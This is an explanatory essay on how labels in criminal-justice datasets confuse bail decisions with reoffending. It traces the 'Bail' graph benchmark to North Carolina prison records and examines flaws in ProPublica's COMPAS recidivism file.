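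The bounds apply to rates, and a developer cannot calculate them directly from the outputs of the study's models. Those models were trained on sets in which half the defendants missed court, compared with 3.8% in reality, so an output of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of missing court. The bounds also assume that the labels for released defendants are correct. Williams and Kolter found that the dockets did not record missed appearances clearly and consistently, so they inferred them from bench warrants and comments on revoked bail. Their rates for released defendants were 4.7% in Allegheny County and 6.1% in Philadelphia, but they cite another Philadelphia study that found 25.8%. The samples differ, but the dockets may well omit many missed appearances.

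Labeling detention as failure can also create a feedback loop if courts use the resulting tool. A high score makes detention more likely, detention produces another "failure" label, and the next version of the tool is trained on that label.

### A bail decision is not a prediction

Even if money played no part and each defendant's release depended only on the judge's decision, that decision would still differ from a forecast of reoffending, because the judge also has to decide how much risk to accept.

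Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, happened to collect recidivism predictions and bail decisions from the same people. They recruited 29 Americans online who reported having served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant read descriptions of the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, including their demographics and criminal history. For each defendant, participants rated on a five-point scale how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years, then answered yes or no to whether the person should get bail.

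| Participant's prediction of reoffending | Average share granted bail | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8–100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9–100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0–100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0–95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0–76.5% |

Participants' bail decisions were clearly related to their predictions of reoffending, but neither reliably predicted the other. Participants would have released 43% of the people they thought likely to reoffend. One participant granted bail to nearly all the defendants they put in that group, and another granted it to none. If a dataset recorded only the bail decisions, a defendant with the same predicted risk could get either label, depending on who decided the case.

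Wang and colleagues gave participants a reason to treat the bail question as a prediction by adding $0.10 to their pay for each bail answer that matched the defendant's recorded recidivism over two years and deducting $0.10 for each that didn't. The bail answers matched 62.4% of the time. Answers given with high confidence were only slightly more accurate, matching 64.9% of the time compared with 61.9% for the rest.

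This is a small study of former jurors, who, unlike judges, did not have to consider jail crowding or press criticism of their mistakes. Some of the variation may also come from the scale, since "likely" could mean 55% to one person and 80% to another. But real judges in the same city also differ widely in how often they release people. Participants also said only whether a defendant should get bail, and no one then had to pay it.

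### The case for learning from decisions

One serious argument for using decisions as labels anyway is that decision-makers know things the dataset lacks. A judge may hear from the defence about a job offer or a sick child, and a worker on a child-abuse hotline hears the call itself. Past decisions might therefore carry information that the other columns don't.

A model trained on release decisions can recover only a little of what judges noticed about defendants but the data didn't record. Each such observation affected one defendant's label, and the model has to score new defendants from the recorded features alone. It learns how judges treated people with those features on average. If defendants with steady jobs usually made a good impression and the data include employment, the model picks up some of the judges' knowledge, but the rest looks like noise.

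De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no outcomes for such people. Reweighting the released defendants cannot help, because none of them are of this kind. A model trained only on released defendants has to extrapolate, and may give a low score to somebody whom every judge considers dangerous. De-Arteaga et al. propose estimating each person's chance of release from past decisions. Where that chance is below a small threshold (5% in their experiments), the developer uses the experts' decision as the label, and in all other cases the observed outcome.

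De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed this into a more general method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. Usually only one expert decides each case, so the apparent agreement might come from a single person who handles all the cases of one kind. The researchers therefore estimate how the prediction would change if each expert's past cases counted slightly more, and discard cases where it depends on only a few experts. They prove that using the experts' decisions as labels in the remaining cases improves the labels on average if those decisions match the construct more often than the recorded outcomes do.

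They tested the method on 46,544 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. The county's risk tool predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, and the researchers used placement within two years as their recorded outcome. But call workers are supposed to find children at risk, including those whose families need help rather than separation. To check how well the models found these families, the researchers used two outcomes that no model had been trained on, whether an investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the family was offered services. A model trained on placement was poor at identifying these families. A model trained on workers' decisions was much better at identifying them but much worse at predicting placement. A model trained on the combined labels was considerably better than the placement model at predicting substantiation and services, and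 matched it on placement.

This is good evidence that decisions can contain information that a narrow outcome misses. But it covers only calls that workers chose to investigate, and both extra outcomes also depend on the judgement of child-welfare staff. The 2018 version of the method did not change overall accuracy on the county's data, probably because there were few calls that workers almost always declined to investigate.

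### Can consistency survive unpaid bail?

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) use pretrial release as an example and state the assumption that the human decision rests on a prediction of the outcome. A release field violates this assumption whenever the judge was willing to release a defendant but the defendant cannot pay the bail.

Requiring near-total agreement gives some protection. In the worked example, 27.6% of the poor stay in jail, far below 95%, so the method would ignore their detention and use outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found similar robustness in simulations based on emergency-department records. When every simulated expert wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority care, the combined labels still did slightly better than outcomes alone, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.807 against 0.795. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs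 priority above one who doesn't.

The protection fails when almost everyone in a group gets the same result. In the simulation where all the experts turned away all women, the AUC of the combined labels fell to 0.602, while the model trained on outcomes stayed at 0.795. Poverty can produce the same pattern even if judges don't agree about risk. For example, judges might set bail in 98% of cases on a serious charge, at a level that 3% of poor defendants and 90% of better-off ones can pay. Then 95.1% of the poor and 9.8% of the better-off would stay in jail. The method would treat the detention of the poor as consistent expert judgement and label them risky, but label the better-off by what they did after release. Checking whether the result depends on a few judges would not catch this, because most poor defendants would be unable to pay whichever judge they got.

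Using the judge's order as the label instead of the release field would remove this error. Both groups in the example got money bail 98% of the time, so their labels would match. A developer with access to court files should be able to make that substitution, but a judge's order may still reflect bias, local custom or a low tolerance for risk. Even the cleanest example in the 2018 paper has the same problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the consistent cases might be defendants who are ineligible for bail, and mention that in New Hampshire this can include people arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic-violence protective order. All judges would detain such a person because the law requires it. Legislators may have had good reasons to think these defendants dangerous, but the judges' agreement adds no evidence that they are.

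De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that nobody can test from past decisions alone whether consistent experts are right, and that shared biases or "exclusionary policies" would pass into the model. As a partial check, they suggest measuring how much the gap in selection rates between groups changes when decisions are added to the labels. In the simulations, the gap changed by 10 to 21 percentage points where the method worked and by 59 where it failed. To apply this check to unpaid bail, a developer would have to compare poor and better-off defendants, but courts seldom keep income data. Neighbourhood income would be a rough substitute.

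The argument from expert consistency therefore supports using judges' orders as labels where there is independent reason to trust the judges' judgement, but not using detention that results from unpaid bail.

### Systems that predict the court on purpose

Sometimes researchers want to study the court's decision itself. Williams and Kolter modelled bail orders to study how magistrates make them. *IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025) presents the Indian Bail Prediction System, which uses the facts of a case to predict whether a High Court will grant bail. For ordinary applications, the label is "bail granted" or "bail not granted", which can be read directly from the judgment and is not a proxy for anything else. The label "bail granted" is correct even if the applicant cannot meet the conditions of bail.

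The researchers compiled 150,430 judgments from five High Courts and used them to adapt phi-4, a Microsoft language model. Their best version, which they also trained on the text of the relevant laws, predicted the outcome with 79% accuracy. About three-quarters of ordinary applications in the dataset succeeded, so if the test cases had a similar mix, always answering "granted" would have been nearly as accurate.

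The same labels would be misleading as a measure of danger. Applicants aged 65 or over got bail in 84% of cases, and those aged 18 to 30 in 68%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that courts may see older people as less likely to flee, or may feel more humanitarian concern for them. A system that forecasts the court's decision should reproduce this difference whatever the reason, but one that estimates risk should not count a judge's sympathy for an ill applicant as evidence that he is safe.

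The distinction becomes harder to maintain when a court uses the forecast. Srivastava and colleagues want their system to assist with bail decisions, reduce delays and promote fairness in a country where people awaiting trial make up more than 75% of prisoners, many of them from disadvantaged backgrounds. A lawyer can use the prediction directly to estimate an applicant's chances. But a judge deciding the application learns from it only what courts usually did in similar cases, because the labels don't record whether those decisions were right.

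## The "Bail" benchmark, where release and reoffending are confused

Machine learning researchers often test new methods on a dataset of 18,876 people called both "Bail" and "Recidivism". The papers that use it disagree about whether its label records a court's decision or a later crime. Most of them study the fairness of graph neural networks. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and a graph neural network classifies each node using its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. If most links join people of the same race, using the features of linked nodes can make the predictions depend more heavily on race.

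### From a table to a graph

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced the dataset along with two graphs of bank customers. The paper used the dataset to test NIFTY, a training method meant to keep a network's predictions steady when someone's recorded race changes or small errors enter the data.

They began with a table of 18 features per person and added the edges themselves. For each pair of people, they calculated a similarity score from the distance d between their features, apparently 1/(1 + d), although the printed formula has a minimum where the distance should be. They linked two people if their similarity was at least 60% of the maximum. If the most similar pair had identical features, the maximum would be 1, and any two people at a distance of 2/3 or less would get an edge. This produced 321,308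 edges, or about 34 per person. An edge means only that two people have similar features, and they may never have met.

Switching the person's race changed 9.0% of the predictions made by a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph network. NIFTY cut this to 0.8%, while the AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.814.

### What papers say the label is

Agarwal and colleagues describe the people as defendants released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009. Their main text gives the two classes as "bail", meaning unlikely to commit a violent crime if released, and "no bail", meaning likely to. Their appendix says that the model predicts who is more likely to commit "a violent or nonviolent crime". So the original paper already mixes a court decision with two different definitions of reoffending. Later papers have described the label in several ways:

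- Whether the defendant will commit a violent crime, in *FairMILE* (2022).
- Whether the defendant is more likely to commit "a violent or nonviolent crime" once released, in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). This could mean any crime at all, or a choice between the two kinds.
- Whether the defendant is likely to commit a crime, in the text of *BeMap* (2023), where "bail" means likely and "no bail" means unlikely, the reverse of the original. A table in the same paper calls the label "Bail decision".
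- Whether the defendant is "on bail or not", in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023), and, in nearly the same words, *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024).
- "Whether or not the defendant with bail", in *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023). A verb is missing, so this could mean that a court granted bail or that the defendant managed to pay it.

The "on bail or not" version of the label contradicts the description of the people. If all 18,876 people were released on bail, they would all have the same "on bail" label. But the counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) add up to 11,772 people with one label and 7,104 with the other.

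Those counts also make the violent-crime version unlikely. Even the smaller class is 38% of the total, whereas the Dane County study recorded new violent criminal activity in 5.7% of cases.

### What a fairness score would mean

Papers on this dataset usually report two fairness measures. Let ŷ be the model's prediction, y the label and s the person's race, each coded 0 or 1. The statistical parity gap is

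|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|,

the difference between the two groups in how often the model predicts a 1. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference calculated only among people whose label really is 1. Its meaning therefore depends on what a 1 stands for.

| If y = 1 means | The parity gap compares | The equal opportunity gap compares |
|---|---|---|
| A court granted bail | How often the model predicts bail | How often it predicts bail for people who were granted it |
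| The defendant paid bail | How often the model predicts payment | How often it predicts payment for people who paid |
| The person committed a new crime | How often the model flags people as risky | How often it flags people who did offend |
| The person committed no new crime | How often the model clears people | How often it clears people who did not offend |

If the label is the court's decision and judges wrongly refused bail to many black defendants, those defendants have y = 0 and the equal opportunity gap leaves them out. A model could therefore have a gap of zero while copying the judges' mistakes. If the label is payment, a gap of zero means the model identifies people with money equally well in both groups.

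Reversing the label, as *BeMap* does, leaves the parity gap unchanged but can change the equal opportunity gap. For example, a model might flag 60% of reoffenders in both racial groups, but wrongly flag 30% of the non-reoffenders in one group and 15% in the other. Its equal opportunity gap is zero if 1 means a new crime, but 15 percentage points if 1 means no new crime.

The raw data are just as ambiguous. Qian and colleagues' counts imply that 41% of one racial group and 34% of the other have the less common label. If that label means bail, courts granted it to the first group more often, but if it means a new crime, the first group reoffended more often.

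### Where the data come from

Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2015 article on race and sentencing by Kareem Jordan and Tina Freiburger as the source of their bail records. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a US Department of Justice collection of court records from those years, covering 151,461 defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties. The study's cleaned version has 47,141 people, all released before trial. Neither number is close to the 18,876 defendants in the Bail benchmark.

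A much older dataset fits better. Schmidt and Witte (1988), in *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980*, collected records of people released from the state's prisons in the twelve months ending in June 1978 and the twelve months ending in June 1980. After they removed defective records, the two groups had 9,327 and 9,549 people, for a total of exactly 18,876.

The number of variables also matches. The codebook lists 19, including RECID, which records whether the person returned to prison. Using RECID as the label leaves 18 features, the same number as in the graph dataset. The codebook's race variable, WHITE, is 0 for black people and 1 for everyone else, and *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* describes the race attribute as "white or not".

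*Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020), an earlier paper by one of the dataset's creators, links the two descriptions. It describes one of its datasets as "bail outcomes" from two state courts between 1990 and 2009, but cites Schmidt and Witte's 1988 dataset, which cannot contain records from the 1990s. This version has only about 8,000 cases, but the paper's results imply that roughly 63% had the favourable label, close to the 62% in the larger class of the graph dataset. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) also has results for a dataset called "Bail", and the only plausible source among its references is Schmidt and Witte.

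The wording may have come from a different project. *How do I fool you?* (2019), a study of whether misleading explanations make people trust a model, used bail data from 1990 to 2009 and cited earlier work by Lakkaraju. Someone may have attached the description of those court records to the North Carolina file, but this is a guess. Other machine-learning researchers described the North Carolina data correctly at the time. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) calls the dataset "recidivism" and says it covers people released from the state's prisons in 1978 and 1980.

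Agarwal and colleagues print no column names, so readers cannot check the variables one by one from the paper, and the data's origin remains unconfirmed. However, an exact match on the number of people is unlikely to be chance, and North Carolina's prisons are by far the most likely source. Comparing the header of the graph dataset's file with the codebook, and then the values in each column, should settle the question.

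### What the label would be if the match is right

RECID is 1 if a person returned to a North Carolina prison before April 1984, when researchers searched the state's records. The 1978 group therefore had 70 to 81 months to return, and the 1980 group only 46 to 57. Arrests that did not lead to prison and prison sentences in other states don't count. The definition also doesn't separate people imprisoned for a new crime from any sent back for violating parole.

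Everyone in the dataset would then have served a prison sentence and been released before the follow-up began, rather than awaiting trial, so their ability to pay bail would not have determined who appears in the data. The distortions that come from using release as a label would not apply, but the label would still reflect decisions by police, prosecutors and judges.

The variable TIME gives the number of months before a person returned to prison. According to the codebook, the value is meaningless for people who never returned and is usually zero. A model given TIME can therefore infer most of the labels from it, since a positive value nearly always means that the person returned. The 18 features appear to include TIME, because there would be only 17 without it.

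Reported accuracy is consistent with such a leak. Ross and colleagues' standard network was right 64% of the time, hardly better than always giving the more common answer. A similar network in Qian and colleagues' study was right 88% of the time on the graph dataset. Different samples and training methods could explain part of that gap, so it doesn't prove there is a leak.

Missing data would be another problem. The codebook places 8,519 of the 18,876 people, or 45%, in a "missing data" group. Their entries for alcohol and drug problems are all zero, but the codebook says these zeros are meaningless. A model trained with the zeros as real values would treat these people as having no recorded alcohol or drug problem.

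### The critique of the graph

Qian and colleagues tested whether the edges in popular fairness datasets are useful. They compared graph networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that uses each person's features and ignores the edges. They tuned every model's settings and averaged the results over five runs. One of the graph networks, FairGNN, is trained to hide race from a second network that is trained to detect it.

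| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no graph | 88.1% | 0.907 | 0.76 | 4.42 |
| GCN | 84.5% | 0.888 | 7.43 | 4.31 |
| FairGNN | 84.5% | 0.891 | 7.32 | 4.25 |
| NIFTY | 77.7% | 0.813 | 5.04 | 4.47 |

The plain network was the most accurate and had by far the smallest parity gap. Qian and colleagues write that it beat the two fairness methods on every measure, but FairGNN had a slightly smaller equal opportunity gap. The four models' equal opportunity gaps are too close to rank.

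Their explanation is that the edges repeat what the features already contain. About 78% of edges in the Bail graph join people with the same label, compared with an expected 53% if people were paired by chance (both calculated from the paper's figures). But the edges are derived from the features, so a network that sees the features gains little from the edges, and averaging over neighbours can blur real differences between people. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* had explained a plain network's good results the same way a year earlier.

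Qian and colleagues then built a "New Bail" graph with the same people. They removed 40,000 edges between people of different races and added a similar number between people who shared both race and label. The GCN's accuracy rose to 92.2%, ahead of the plain network. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the labels to place the new edges, so the graph contains information about the labels that a court would not have when assessing a new defendant.

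In their critique, Qian and colleagues did not notice the problem with the label. They describe the people as defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009, but give the classes as "Bail/no bail" and say the task is to predict bail status. New Bail keeps the old labels, so it has the same problem.

### Still in use

Researchers were still using the dataset in 2025 and 2026. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) studies how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained graph network. It describes the dataset's nodes as defendants released on bail and the goal as predicting the "bail decision". *Fair Graph Machine Learning under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (2023) proposes a method for cases where information such as race is missing, and its presentation at ICLR 2026 included results on Bail.

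The *PyGDebias* library helps keep the dataset in use. According to its PyPI page, researchers can load the graph by name and compare fairness methods on it. The page repeats the description of the data as state-court defendants released on bail, but lists 403,977 edges instead of the original 321,308, without explanation.

The meaning of the label matters more when comparing algorithms on fairness than on speed or accuracy. A method that fits a column of zeros and ones better than other methods does so whatever the column is called. But researchers choose a fairness measure according to which mistakes do harm, and that depends on what the label means. A false "1" could mean wrongly predicting that a judge will grant bail, or wrongly predicting that someone will go back to prison.

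## What the COMPAS dataset records as recidivism

The journalists who built the COMPAS dataset published their method, whereas researchers have to infer the origin of the Bail benchmark from row counts and citations. The main label in COMPAS is a field named two_year_recid, which is 1 if the person was charged with a new crime within two years of receiving a COMPAS score and 0 otherwise. The field does not record whether a court released anyone on bail. Time in jail still affects the labels, because it determines how long a person was free to commit a new offence and, for some people, whether they appear in the file.

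### Who received a score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, reports that Northpointe derives COMPAS scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company keeps the formula secret but told the reporters that it includes education and whether the person has a job. A defendant's economic position can therefore affect the score as well as the chance of making bail.

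In Broward County, most defendants answer the questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that 69% of people in the data did so on the day they were jailed or the day after. Each defendant gets at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

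For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters asked the county sheriff for every COMPAS score from 2013 and 2014 and received data on 18,610 people. Because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, the reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

They then added about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, jail records from the sheriff, and prison records from the state, matching people by first name, last name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 15 people (3.75%) had the wrong records attached. Such a mistake can add a stranger's charge to someone's record or leave out one of their own.

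The clerk's records also cover only Broward County. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* warns that a new offence elsewhere does not count as recidivism. A man released in Broward and charged a month later in neighbouring Miami-Dade would be labelled 0.

The dataset exists in several versions, and papers that say they use "the COMPAS data" may mean any of these:

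| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013 or 2014 | 18,610 |
| People scored before trial | 11,757 |
| People left after the first exclusions | 10,331 |
| Two-year file | 7,214 |
| Two-year file with a 30-day filter | 6,172 |

The first exclusions removed 719 people for whom the reporters found no matching case, and everyone with one of the last 756 ID numbers (the groups overlap). Barenstein could find no reason for dropping the 756.

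### What counts as a new crime

ProPublica's reporters took their definition of recidivism from a 2009 Northpointe study, which defined it as "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". They interpreted this as an offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person was scored. Elsewhere, their methodology calls the same outcome a new charge or a new arrest. Those are different stages of a case, as the burglary suspect's file showed, but the terms all refer to one label in this dataset.

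The reporters did not count traffic tickets or some local ordinance violations. They also left out charges for crimes committed before the screening. So if a man was screened in March and charged in June with a burglary from the previous year, the June charge would not make him a recidivist.

The reporters also did not count arrests for missing court as recidivism. A released defendant who skipped a hearing and went back to jail for it is labelled 0 unless he also faced a new charge. The label therefore can't be used to measure failure to appear, and the reporters did not analyse the separate COMPAS score for that outcome.

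ProPublica chose two years to match Northpointe's description of what the score predicts, although the company's guide for practitioners refers to a new offence rather than a new arrest.

### Where jail and release enter the file

The file contains custody information, which may be why some readers take it for bail data. D-Lab's teaching text *Bias in the algorithm* lists the fields c_jail_in and c_jail_out, the times at which a person entered and left jail in the case that led to the score. But an exit date doesn't show why someone left. The person may have paid bail, gone home on a promise to return, had the case dismissed, or been transferred to prison. A one-day stay probably means release before trial, but a four-month stay could mean that the defendant couldn't pay bail or that he pleaded guilty and served a short sentence.

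As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out, the file doesn't clearly indicate whether people were detained or released before trial, so researchers who need this information have to infer it and may do so differently. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis for a Python fairness toolkit, calculates length of stay from the jail entry and exit dates and finds a correlation of 0.21 with the COMPAS score. People with higher scores tended to stay in jail somewhat longer, but the correlation can't show whether this was because of how the judge read the score, because bail was higher, because they had less money or because they received a longer sentence.

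Another field, days_b_screening_arrest, gives the number of days between the arrest and the screening, not how long anyone waited for release. The reporters used it to check that they had matched each score to the right case. If the dates were more than 30 days apart, they assumed they had the wrong offence. This check and a few smaller exclusions reduce the two-year file from 7,214 people to 6,172.

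The start, end and event columns are easier to misread. ProPublica created them for a survival analysis, which follows people for different lengths of time and estimates how quickly an event happens. Each person's follow-up starts on the day of the score and runs until a new offence or 1 April 2016, when the records end. The reporters excluded time people spent in jail or prison, so one person can have several intervals, and 10,314 defendants produced 13,344 observations.

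*Auditing the COMPAS Score* displays the first row of the two-year file, which shows how the "end" column can mislead. The man's interval runs from day 0 to day 327 with no event, and his label is 0. He entered custody for a week on day 327, but observation continued after that, because a label of 0 requires two full years outside custody. Treating the "end" value as his total time at risk would miss more than half of it. The row also doesn't show why he was in custody, only that the reporters did not count it as a new crime.

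### How a jail stay can change the label

The two-year file keeps only people who had a new charge within two years or had spent at least two years outside a correctional facility by the time the records end. Under this rule, the same conduct can produce different entries.

Suppose police arrest a man on 1 March 2013 and he gets his score that day. On day 60 a friend will suggest a break-in, and if the man is free, he will go along and the police will catch him. If he pays his bail on the first day, his label is therefore 1. If he can't raise the money and spends 100 days in jail, he misses the break-in. If he then stays out of trouble, he will have 1,027 free days without a new charge by 1 April 2016, and his label will be 0. The difference in the label comes entirely from whether he paid bail.

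Jail can also remove someone from the file, or turn a 0 into a 1:

| Case | Released at once | Held for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 March 2013, would join a break-in on day 60 and do nothing later | 1 | 0 |
| Scored 1 February 2014, no new offence by 1 April 2016 | 0 (790 free days) | Not in the file (690 free days) |
| Scored 1 March 2013, new offence on day 760 | 0 (760 free days) | 1 (660 free days) |

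The last row assumes that time in custody does not count toward the two years, which is how Barenstein describes the field. If it did count, both entries would be 0.

Stopping the clock makes the comparison fairer because everyone with a 0 had the same minimum time to be rearrested. We still can't know from it what the man in the first row would have done on day 60.

The situation in the second row was fairly common. Among people without a new charge who were scored before mid-January 2014, Barenstein estimated that 88% to 92% had two years outside jail and prison. For those scored at the end of March 2014, the share was about 71%. Even in the earlier period, roughly one in ten people without a new charge is missing because of time in custody. The rule keeps people with a new charge however long they were held. Fewer than 2% of them seem to have committed the new offence while in custody.

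### The cut-off that applied to only some people

Barenstein found a larger mistake by plotting the dates when people were scored. The records end on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up. The two-year file should have excluded them all. It excluded those without a new charge but kept 998 who had one, because a new charge was enough for inclusion on its own.

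The file contains 3,251 people labelled as recidivists and 3,963 labelled as non-recidivists, a recidivism rate of 45.1%. Without the 998 extra people, there are 2,253 recidivists and the rate is

2,253 / (2,253 + 3,963) = 36.2%.

The recorded recidivism rate also depends on the screening date. It is between 35% and 38% in each quarter before April 2014, and 100% in the last two quarters of that year. A model given the screening date can learn to predict reoffending for everyone scored late in 2014. A random split into training and test data would not expose the problem, because everyone scored late in 2014 has a label of 1 in both parts and the model would seem unusually accurate.

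The correction changes some measures of COMPAS much more than others. The share of people with medium or high scores who had a new charge falls from 61% to 52%. The false positive rate stays at 32.3% because it is calculated only from people without a new charge, and the correction removes none of them. The share of recidivists with low scores hardly changes either, since the 998 extra people had scores similar to those of other recidivists.

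The corrected file still omits people who had no new charge and spent too long in custody. If they are a tenth of the total, about 416 people are missing, and adding them back lowers the recidivism rate to about 34%. Barenstein also gets 34% from a survival analysis of all 10,331 people, though the two groups differ and the match may be partly coincidence. The false positive rate also depends on the missing people's scores. It would be 39% if all 416 had medium or high scores, and 29% if all had low ones.

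Because of the mistake, models that other researchers train on the file will make predictions that are too high on average. It did not affect COMPAS itself, which Northpointe had already developed.

### Both sides used the same labels

ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism and compared them with the labels in the two-year file. Among people without a new charge, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The reporters concluded that the tool made different mistakes for the two groups.

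Northpointe published a 37-page reply, objecting that the reporters had neglected the difference in recidivism rates between the groups. Northpointe focused on what happened to people with the same score, and by this measure the groups are closer.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among people without a new charge | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new charge | 28% | 48% |
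| New charge, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| New charge, among people with a low score | 35% | 29% |

The first two rows support ProPublica's complaint, and the last two support Northpointe's claim that a given score means roughly the same for both groups. The same counts can produce both results because 51% of black defendants in the file have a new charge, compared with 39% of white defendants.

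Let p be the share of a group with a new charge, V the share of people with a medium or high score who have one, and M the share of people with a new charge who had a low score. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − M).

If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, at the averages for the whole file (61% and 37%), the false positive rates would still be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in the two groups' recorded recidivism rates.

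That makes the accuracy of p important, and p is a rate of recorded charges. Barenstein notes that Northpointe's reply used ProPublica's datasets and missed the cut-off mistake. Barenstein's correction lowers p to 43% and 30%, and the share of medium and high scorers with a new charge to 55% and 49%, but leaves both false positive rates unchanged. Northpointe and its critics disagreed about which errors matter, but both treated a charge in the clerk's records as the truth about who reoffended. If arrests are a less reliable guide to offending in one group than in the other, that difference won't appear in either side's figures.

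ProPublica and Northpointe also disagreed about which scores to count as predictions of recidivism. Northpointe said that including medium scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the company's manual links medium and high scores to more interest from supervision agencies. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap was smaller in percentage points, but black defendants without a new charge were now three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

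### Scores mistaken for detention

Some researchers have treated the COMPAS data as if it recorded bail decisions. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, propose a general method for finding the best decision rule that satisfies a chosen definition of fairness. To test it on the COMPAS data, they reduced the score to two values, interpreting 1 as detention and 0 as release on bail.

A judge, not COMPAS, decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge sees the score, and the defendant may then have to post bail. Of the 3,317 people in ProPublica's two-year file with a medium or high score, 2,035 had a new charge within two years, nearly all while out of custody. Some of them may have stayed in jail until their first case ended, but others must have been released within days, and their scores can't be used to tell which.

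Their method gives a decision rule −1 point for each detention, +1 for releasing someone who does not reoffend, and −θ for releasing someone who does. If a person's chance of reoffending is p, release is the better choice when

(1 − p) − θp > −1, or p < 2 / (1 + θ).

The output is a rule for assigning scores, but Balakrishnan and colleagues call the rate at which it assigns them an "incarceration rate". In their results, this rate rose with θ, and fairness constraints reduced the difference between racial groups. These results show that the method can trade one goal against another, but not how many people would go to jail, because the calculation leaves out the judge and the bail amount.

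The cut-off mistake could reverse the decision in a calculation like this. With θ = 4, release is the better choice when the chance of reoffending is below 40%. A rule that assigned everyone the average rate would detain everyone if it used the uncorrected rate of 45.1%, but release everyone if it used the corrected rate of 36.2%.

Bao and colleagues found related mistakes in other work. They cite a 2017 paper by Zafar and others as one that calls "granted bail" the positive decision, although many people granted bail can't pay it and remain in jail. They also mention experiments that treated a high-risk prediction as the result a defendant would want, only because the dataset codes recidivism as 1 and computer scientists call 1 the positive class.

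The people in the file were awaiting trial when they were scored, so descriptions of them as parolees or as people convicted of the crime are wrong. Northpointe complained that their legal status was unclear. ProPublica replied that the sheriff's data gave each person's status at the time of scoring, and that the analysis included only those scored before trial. The datasheet written to help users of the file lists "offender age" and "race of offender", although some of these people may never have been convicted of anything.

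The file names also make it easy to compare the labels with the wrong score. In an early reanalysis, the GitHub user abegong (2016) compared the score for violence with the labels for recidivism of any kind. Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, pointed this out in the comments, and abegong found that the results fitted noticeably better with the right score.

### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

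By June 2021, 81 of the 558 fairness papers surveyed in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* had used COMPAS, more than any other dataset except Adult, a set of US census records. Most of these papers use COMPAS to show that a new algorithm is fairer than older ones, not to study bail or Broward County. That comparison requires data about real people that includes race.

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a fairness benchmark. One of their objections is that researchers choose an arbitrary cutoff score and treat everyone above it as a predicted reoffender, even though the highest-scoring groups often have low rearrest rates. They cite another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, whose highest-scoring group in Kentucky had a 26% rearrest rate. The objection is weaker for COMPAS, since ProPublica estimated that 61% of men and 48% of women with high scores in Broward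 County reoffended within two years.

Their objection to the two-year window is stronger. A pretrial tool is supposed to help a judge decide what to do until the case ends. If a case closes after four months and the person is arrested a year later, the new arrest falls outside the period the judge was deciding about, but the file still labels the person a recidivist. ProPublica took the two-year window from Northpointe's description of the score, so the label is a reasonable test of the company's claim, but it is a poor label for training a new model meant to guide pretrial release.

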